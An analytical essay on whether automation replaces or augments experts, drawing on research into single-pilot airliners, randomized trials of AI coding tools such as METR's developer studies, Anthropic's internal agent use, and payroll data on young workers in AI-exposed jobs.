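Airlines have a financial reason to cut crews further. ATI estimates that large airlines need at least 10 pilots per aircraft to cover all its flying hours. At the median American pilot's salary, halving that number would save about $1.1 million a year per aircraft. But European rules require two pilots on any airliner with a jet engine or more than nine passenger seats.

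One reason is that the second pilot takes over if the first falls ill. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

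Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment is more common. In a survey of European pilots, crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, including severe tiredness, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That is about once in every 200 periods of two and a half hours. The survey didn't define the term, and pilots who had noticed a case may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate could be much lower. Even if it is, a lone pilot has no colleague to notice the impairment.

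The other reason is cross-checking, in which each pilot watches what the other does and speaks up when something looks wrong. Under the rule for keeping a human check, a check that rarely finds anything can still be worth keeping when an error could kill hundreds of people.

### One pilot awake, the other asleep

Aircraft makers, including Airbus, have proposed a halfway step in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other slept. Two pilots could then cover a flight that now needs three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, which reported in June 2025.

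Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, started from a description of how two pilots handle each situation a flight might meet, from a change of altitude to a fuel leak or a hijacking. They then asked what would change if one of them were asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, the survey of pilots and two experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator and one in an A350. The pilot flying was alone for up to 150 minutes at a time.

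Fatigue was the clearest problem. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The arrangement was meant to let one pilot rest, but it made the other drowsy, with nobody there to notice. In an older simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation, and pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors that track their heart or brain activity.

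Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, though they might miss subtle signs. Cargo flights, where the public might more easily accept a smaller crew, have no cabin crew to do this.

In an emergency, the second pilot may not be able to help right after being woken, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet while one pilot is asleep, both have 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they stop thinking clearly. In the experiments, pilots struggled to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after an interruption.

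The third gap was cross-checking. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot who was alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours.

Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been flying alone, though the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots' workload stayed comfortable during routine solo flying.

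Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated." This is weaker than finding that the idea is dangerous. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to build, so the researchers mostly judged the proposal against today's cockpits. EASA responded by focusing its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for crews of two, such as systems that monitor alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if that technology is proven first.

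### One pilot for the whole flight

The companion report on single-pilot airliners, a review of existing research, lists the same hazards but also concludes that an airliner is safe with one pilot only if it can fly with none. If the only pilot collapses during take-off or landing, the aircraft has to detect this almost instantly, choose an airport and land by itself.

This makes the second pilot's job unusually hard to automate separately. Part of that job is to take over from the first pilot, and a machine that can do that can also do most of the first pilot's job. The move from two pilots to one may therefore come late, and the move from one to none may follow soon after. ATI quotes a NASA director who asked whether one pilot is just "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots".

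A pilot on the ground could instead back up several flights at once. Aircraft would then depend on a secure radio link, and the ground pilot might have to take over a flight in trouble after hours of boredom.

NASA and the FAA tested smaller crews in a simulator study that NASA published in 2017. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque in pairs, in pairs with one pilot resting, or alone. Some flights were normal, and others included faults such as a fuel leak or unreliable speed readings.

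Every crew landed safely, including the pilots flying alone. But when there was a fault, single pilots had a significantly higher workload than the other crews, and they dropped tasks and skipped steps. Pairs used checklists more accurately and held their flight path better. Pilots called single-pilot flying unacceptable even when nothing went wrong.

The landings partly support defenders of smaller crews. But with 18 crews and a handful of faults, the experiment could show only that single pilots can usually cope, and airlines need them to cope nearly every time. Those defenders could also say that the simulator had no new technology, that the pilots were used to working in pairs and that the ratings came from people whose jobs were at stake.

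### What regulators have done in 2026

The most concrete change this year was toward requiring more pilots. On 29 September 2026 the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The German site aero.de attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). Because these are old two-pilot designs, the decision is weak evidence about aircraft designed for one pilot.

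Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that Europe's aviation safety agency is moving towards AI requirements specific to aviation.

Emergency landing systems are the technology to watch, because they do the job of a backup pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, can choose an airport, alert controllers and land after a passenger presses a button. So far these systems are used in small aircraft, which often have only one pilot, so they add a backup where there was none. On an airliner, the same system would have to match a trained copilot.

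Unions expect airlines to try again. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the UN's aviation body, federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that the real aim is to cut labour costs. They have an interest in saying so, but they also point out that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, and that a pilot who spends much of each flight alone learns less. The safety studies mostly leave this out.

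### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and cockpits, still explains much of the difficulty. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable. But they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

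Bainbridge saw several problems with this. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. People can't watch a screen closely for long when almost nothing happens on it. And the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors will never do. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

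Later research on pilots supports her, with a qualification. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were rusty but could still handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that practising the physical task alone isn't enough.

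The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how quickly such weaknesses can matter. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and neither understood what was happening. The captain returned from a rest about a minute and a half later, too late to work it out. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The accident had several causes, but it is a warning to both sides. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude, yet having three pilots on board did not prevent the crash.

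### How far the cockpit resembles an office

Office workers lack much of the protection that the second pilot has. A regulator has to approve an airliner's minimum crew, while most firms can stop having a person review reports whenever they like. Medicine and a few other professions have legal limits on this, but most office jobs have none. Few data scientists have bargaining power like that of the pilots' union, which kept a third person in United's 737s for 13 years after the FAA had certified the aircraft for two.

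A failing aircraft also can't wait for help, so somebody who can fly has to be on board. An AI system that gets stuck on a report can stop and send it to an expert, who might cover dozens of systems. Airlines would need secure links, new cockpits and years of certification before one person on the ground could back up several flights, while an office would need little more than a shared inbox. This suggests that partial automation could reduce the number of experts more easily in offices than in cockpits.

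Bainbridge's problem may be worse in offices. Regulators require airline pilots to practise handling failures in a simulator regularly, but few firms ask an analyst who now reviews AI-built pipelines to build one by hand every six months. If she loses the skill, she catches fewer errors, which weakens the case for having her check at all.

The loss of the other cockpit roles is a closer parallel to AI, because it didn't depend on safety rules. Suppose a team has a data engineer who builds pipelines and a data scientist who uses them. If AI builds the pipelines and the data scientist handles the few that fail, she produces more and may earn more, but the engineer's role is gone. A survey of the people still on the team would find that AI had augmented all of them. A survey of cockpits in 1990 would similarly have found satisfied pilots and hardly any navigators.

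## Coding, from assistant to agent

Many software developers already work much like the team in that example, having AI build the software and then dealing with the results. Four years ago the tools could only suggest the next few lines of code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the change among its own engineers in *When AI builds itself*. At first they copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors. In 2025 agents began to write and edit whole files, and now they also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Researchers have tried to measure how the tools affect developers' productivity, but this has become harder as the tools have improved.

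### Trials of tools that suggest code

GitHub Copilot suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to each write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave Copilot to a random 45 of them (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Programmers were timed until their program passed twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. Less experienced programmers gained more.

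The experiment was small, and the confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 percent. The task also suited the tool, since the public code that language models learn from includes many simple web servers. The programmers earned more for finishing faster, and their code was checked only against the twelve tests.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, uses data from Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers before the rest. Microsoft started in 2022 and the other two in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere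 from 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers again gained more and were more likely to adopt the tool.

These studies are good evidence for the task claim. But the workplace trials counted pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), and a developer with an AI tool might split the same work into more of them. METR designed its trial to avoid this problem.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

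In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks had already been described, developers could not appear more productive by splitting them up. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the tasks took two hours on average, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

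When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five of them contributed. Many were specific to the setting. The developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and reviewers held changes to high standards. A newcomer to a small project has more to gain from a tool that can read the whole codebase in seconds. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower, so it barely excludes no effect.

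The gap between what developers believed and what happened has held up better than the slowdown, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. People can also underestimate the help, as the freelancers in the Copilot experiment did when they guessed that the tool raised their productivity by 35 percent.

### Why the trial stopped working

In August 2025 METR started a larger version of its trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and advised readers not to rely on them.

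| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 employees | 26% more tasks | about 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experts | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 of those experts | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
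| METR, late 2025, new | 47 recruits | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The returning developers seem to have gone from slower to faster with AI, but both late-2025 intervals include zero. A larger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

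Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. Using AI for everything would cut her 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5 percent. If she leaves out the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 5 percent.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of about 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up substantially. This fits METR's view that its estimates are probably too low because the missing tasks were the ones AI would have sped up most.

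Agents cause another problem for trials that time each task, because a developer can do something else while an agent works. Say she needs 75 minutes to fix a bug by hand. With an agent, she writes instructions for 10 minutes, the agent works for an hour, and she checks the result for 15 minutes. If she waits for it, the fix takes 85 minutes, and the trial records a slowdown of 13 percent. If instead she starts three agents one after another on three bugs, she finishes all three in 115 minutes rather than 225. Each fix still takes 85 to 95 minutes from start to finish, so the trial again records a slowdown, although she got nearly twice as much done. Counting only the 25 minutes she spent on each bug overstates the gain, because it implies that she was three times as fast.

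Timing one person on one task made sense when the person did the task and the tool helped. Once agents do the tasks, a developer's output depends on how many agents she can direct and check at once, and timing a single task doesn't measure that. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even fewer would agree to work without AI.

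### What METR has measured since

METR next surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, distinguishing speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken her a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she hasn't gained a week's worth of value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

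Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users were probably more likely to respond.

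METR's latest study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a whole company. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

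This approach avoids the problems with timing individuals, because it doesn't matter who did which task or how many agents ran at once. But it measures how fast the product improves, not how much each developer contributes, and it can't show whether the company needs more or fewer developers.

### The bottleneck calculation

Developers who code much faster don't necessarily finish much more software, because coding is only part of the job. Dubach (2026) puts it at 25 to 35 percent of the software lifecycle. If coding takes a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

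1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 30 percent, doubling the speed of coding raises output by 18 percent. Making coding instantaneous raises it by 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7), the most any coding tool can achieve while the other stages take as long as before. With Dubach's range for *s*, this limit is between 33 and 54 percent. The limit is known as Amdahl's law, after a computer architect who used it to show how little a faster part can speed up a whole machine.

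A developer who spends 30 percent of her week on coding can't triple her output just by coding faster. If her output does triple, AI must also be doing some of her other work. Suppose specification (deciding what the software should do) takes 20 percent of the work, coding 30, testing 20, review 15 and release 15.

| Stages that take people no time | Human work left | Output compared with before |
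|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Coding and testing | 50% | 2 times |
| Coding, testing and review | 35% | 2.9 times |
| Coding, testing, review and release | 20% | 5 times |
| All five | None | No limit from human time |

Automating testing alone would raise output by 25 percent, but once coding is automated, automating testing would raise it by 40 percent. Each stage that AI takes over makes the next one more worth automating, which is also why firms have a strong incentive to automate the last task.

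The calculation assumes that every finished change needs as much specification, testing and review as before. This no longer seems true at Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding were 30 percent of the work and the other stages took as long per change as before, the increase could not have exceeded 43 percent. So either people spend less time on the other stages for each line of code, or much of the new code needs little specification, testing or review.

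Both are probably true. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, such as long-postponed cleanup. Kwa (2026) of METR estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

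### Which stages agents now do

Agents have largely taken over the coding at Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership puts the share above 90 percent, counting scripts and experimental code. One employee had not written any code in about five months. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, and a company that makes coding agents will adopt them sooner than a bank or a hospital.

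Testing and debugging have also shifted toward agents, which can run a program, read the error and try again. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take a person two or three days. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's agents were still failing most complex inference tasks in November.

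At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it can merge. The company checked past incidents on its website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is strong evidence that Claude adds to human review. It doesn't show that Claude could replace human review, which also depends on how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

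Most companies seem to be stuck at this stage. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. A team that writes code faster than it can check it either waits for reviewers or releases more bugs. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, which Dubach cites, 66 percent of developers named AI answers that are "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration.

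Anthropic also expects human review to become its bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could then stop reviewing code where a bug would do little harm, such as internal scripts, and keep people reviewing code for systems like payments.

There is less evidence on release. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. One engineer oversaw the work and thought it would have taken a person four years. However, the work was repetitive, and an error count could confirm that it had succeeded.

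People still do most of the specification. Anthropic reports large but narrowing gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate model preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the person's choice 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the researchers chose moments when people had done badly, the increase is more informative than either percentage. By September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

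### Jobs for developers

If software is cheaper to make and demand for it is elastic, companies should want more developers. American job advertisements are consistent with that so far. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software listings have risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers has fallen 20 percent. *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), a machine-written brief on the Chinese news site DoNews, cites data from the job site Indeed that software postings have grown since Claude Code launched in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7 percent. Senior positions made up 71 percent of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, and AI-related positions made up 37 percent (a job can be both).

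The AI-related jobs complicate the case for elastic demand. An investment boom is probably paying for some of these developers to build AI products or bring AI into their companies, and they might be in demand even if ordinary software had not become cheaper.

The recovery may also be fading. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. This need not contradict the Indeed figures, which include employers outside the technology industry. Rachitsky also found that product managers, who decide what a team should build, were doing better than engineers. This is consistent with specification becoming the bottleneck, but it could have other causes.

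According to DoNews, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that developer jobs will grow by about 175,000, or 10 percent, between 2025 and 2035. As in its projection for radiologists, the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace.

### Fewer juniors at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) finds that firms adopting generative AI hired fewer junior workers, even though early trials had found that AI tools helped the least experienced developers most. The study uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers, across all occupations, at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7 percent of the total, and they had 16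 percent of the jobs.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that later adopted AI and at firms that did not. The trends began to diverge in early 2023, and after six quarters junior employment at adopters was about 9 percent lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. The decline in junior jobs was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and it came mainly from slower hiring. Junior workers at adopters were less likely to leave than those at non-adopters.

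Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile this with the trials by distinguishing the tasks AI takes over from the tasks it speeds up. If AI fixes simple bugs by itself, a junior developer loses that task. If it also speeds up her other tasks, the firm needs fewer hours of junior work for those too. She gains only if she can move up into work that seniors used to do. In their job advertisements, firms that adopted AI dropped the tasks exposed to AI from junior positions but didn't measurably add senior tasks to them.

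The measured effect is too small to explain the fall in young developers' employment. If adopters have 16 percent of junior jobs, a 9 percent decline at those firms removes about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs. The true effect could be larger, because firms whose staff use AI but that haven't hired specially for it count as non-adopters, which makes the two groups look more alike. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that comparing firms can't show what happened to the economy as a whole. A junior whom one firm doesn't hire may find a job at another.

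### Other explanations for the fall

American software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed (Pallás, 2026, *Good Night, and Good Luck*), so generative AI can't have started the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund projects that would pay off years later, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both would reduce hiring, and a firm that wants to shrink without layoffs often starts by taking on fewer graduates.

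Hosseini and Lichtinger tested both explanations. They found no sign that junior workers at adopting firms reacted differently to unexpected changes in interest rates than those elsewhere. They also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm, and allowed juniors in each industry to follow their own trend. The gap remained about 9 percent. These tests would not fully account for firms that both over-hired graduates in particular and adopted AI early. But such firms would probably have had unusual junior hiring before 2023, and the estimates were stable from 2018 to the end of 2022, apart from a brief dip in early 2021.

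The job market since then also counts against a purely cyclical explanation. If high interest rates and over-hiring were the only causes, junior hiring should recover along with the rest, but most of the growth in software postings was in senior positions. However, employers may hire experienced people first in any recovery.

Offshoring is harder to rule out. A firm that moved its junior programming to India would show fewer juniors in American data and no change among seniors, just as Hosseini and Lichtinger found, so comparing the two groups within a firm can't separate offshoring from AI. The best evidence against offshoring is that the remaining junior advertisements lost specifically the tasks most exposed to AI. But work that is easy to describe to an agent is also easy to describe to a contractor abroad, so offshoring might have removed some of the same tasks and may account for part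 of the fall in junior employment.

The timing also raises a question about AI's role, because junior hiring at adopters began to fall in early 2023, two years before Claude Code, when the tools could do little more than suggest code and answer questions. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms were anticipating better AI. Not hiring a graduate is cheaper than laying one off two years later, so a firm that expects AI to do junior work soon has a reason to stop hiring juniors now. They add that the decline could be temporary if firms overestimated the technology. Agents can now do much of the work that junior developers used to start with, so a full recovery in junior hiring looks less likely than it did in 2023.

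## What usage and employment data show

Software is an obvious place for AI to start replacing experts instead of augmenting them, because agents already do most of the coding at some companies. Records of which tasks people hand over to AI, and payroll records of whom firms still employ, could show whether this shift has spread beyond software.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. For each report, a Claude model matches a large sample of anonymised conversations to tasks in O\*NET and classifies how the person worked with Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes five patterns of interaction in two groups.

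| Pattern | What the person does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

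The Index separates consumers, who mostly chat with Claude on its website or app, from businesses and developers, whose software sends requests to Claude through its API.

Augmentation accounted for 56 percent of consumer use in January 2025 and automation for 41 percent. By August automation was slightly ahead, at 49 percent to 47, but in November augmentation led again, by 52 percent to 45, according to Anthropic (2026). PPC Land put augmentation at 53 percent in February 2026. Automation accounted for 77 percent of business use in August 2025 and was still dominant in November.

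These numbers seem to show consumers handing over whole tasks less often, but one reason to doubt this is that Anthropic changed the model that classifies conversations. When it ran the August 2025 conversations through two models, one classified 49 percent as automation and the other 45 percent. That difference is as large as the entire drop in automation from August to November, although Anthropic considers such effects modest.

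The other reason is that coding has been moving from the chat website to agents. Suppose 52 of 100 chats are augmentation and 45 are automation, and ten of the automated ones move to Claude Code. Augmentation then makes up 52 of the remaining 90 chats, or 58 percent, even though people are delegating as much as before.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, automation in its business API data "decreased sharply" between November and February. Over the same period, Claude Code grew to a large share of that traffic. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and the Index classifies each request separately, so the fall may be weak evidence of how much work people delegate.

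Anthropic's June 2026 report puts less weight on the split and compares products instead. When people produce a blog post or article, the median chat has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. About two-thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products comes from people delegating more of the same tasks. This comparison is better evidence of a shift toward delegation than the headline series, which has moved up and down.

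### Delegated tasks and replaced workers

Even a clear rise in delegation would not show that AI had replaced anyone. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to translate a paragraph, checks the translation, and puts it in her report. The Index counts the conversation as automation because she handed over the task, but in economic terms AI augmented her work because she checked the result. If her firm used to pay a translator for such paragraphs, the translator has also lost work, but the conversation would look the same if the firm had never hired one.

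The opposite mistake is also possible. When a marketing manager spends an hour revising an advertisement with Claude, her use counts as augmentation, even if she would otherwise have hired a freelance copywriter.

Much of what people do with Claude is not paid work. Personal use made up 42 percent of consumer conversations in February 2026, up from 35 percent in November. The Anthropic Economic Index counts conversations rather than hours, so a request for a recipe counts as much as a request for a financial model.

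Automated business use is closer to substitution, because a company's software can send thousands of requests without anyone reading each answer. Between November and February, the share of API traffic at least doubled for both automated sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting emails, and automated monitoring or trading in financial markets. Companies would probably not have paid people to do some of this work.

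In June, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. However, the survey may miss people who lost their jobs and stopped using Claude for work, and enthusiasts may both delegate more and worry less. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

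Anthropic's employees now delegate more work to AI agents than they can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they build tools to monitor the agents. Staff still produce more code, sales and contracts per person, but the company is hiring a smaller share of junior technical workers. AI seems to be augmenting existing staff while reducing the need for new ones, though only employment data can confirm whether the same is true at other firms.

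### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known study of such data, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

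The employment data show no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI.

For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 employed in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, there were about 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

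The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent, using a method that adjusted for changes at each firm. The new method gives a gap of 15 percent for July 2025, so the gap has grown by four points in a year rather than six.

The gap comes from hiring. Fewer young workers left exposed jobs than before, but firms also hired fewer to replace them. Base pay has barely adjusted. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Unemployment figures can miss this effect because a graduate who isn't hired may take a job in a less exposed occupation or go back to university, and then doesn't count as unemployed. TechInformed describes a paper by Anthropic's economists that found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence of slower hiring at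 ages 22 to 25.

### Where AI automates and where it augments

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index to rank occupations by how much of their Claude use was automation and how much was augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automation, but not in those with the most augmentation.

Because the two kinds of use often occur in the same occupations, they then estimated both effects together, along with overall use. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment growth among workers over 40, including about 2 points for those aged 41 to 49. This pattern is consistent with the augmentation claim for experts and with Hosseini and Lichtinger's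 findings for juniors.

The classification relies on conversations, which can't show whether anyone lost work. The augmentation results are also less clear in later releases of the Index. The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, which uses millions of job postings, finds that the jobs with the most automation also have the most augmentation. Demand was 16 percent more likely to fall for skills exposed to automation than for other skills, and 7 percent more likely to rise for skills exposed to augmentation. An occupation's average can therefore hide gains for some workers and losses for others.

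### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The most serious problem for a causal interpretation is education. The gap shrinks to 9 points when they also adjust for the share of workers with a degree, and to 8 points when they further adjust for interest rates and remote work. The 95 percent interval for the 8-point estimate runs from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher.

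If employers have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the original 18-point figure is much too large. But AI may be the reason employers want fewer graduates, because it is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which is evidence against a fall in graduate hiring being the whole explanation.

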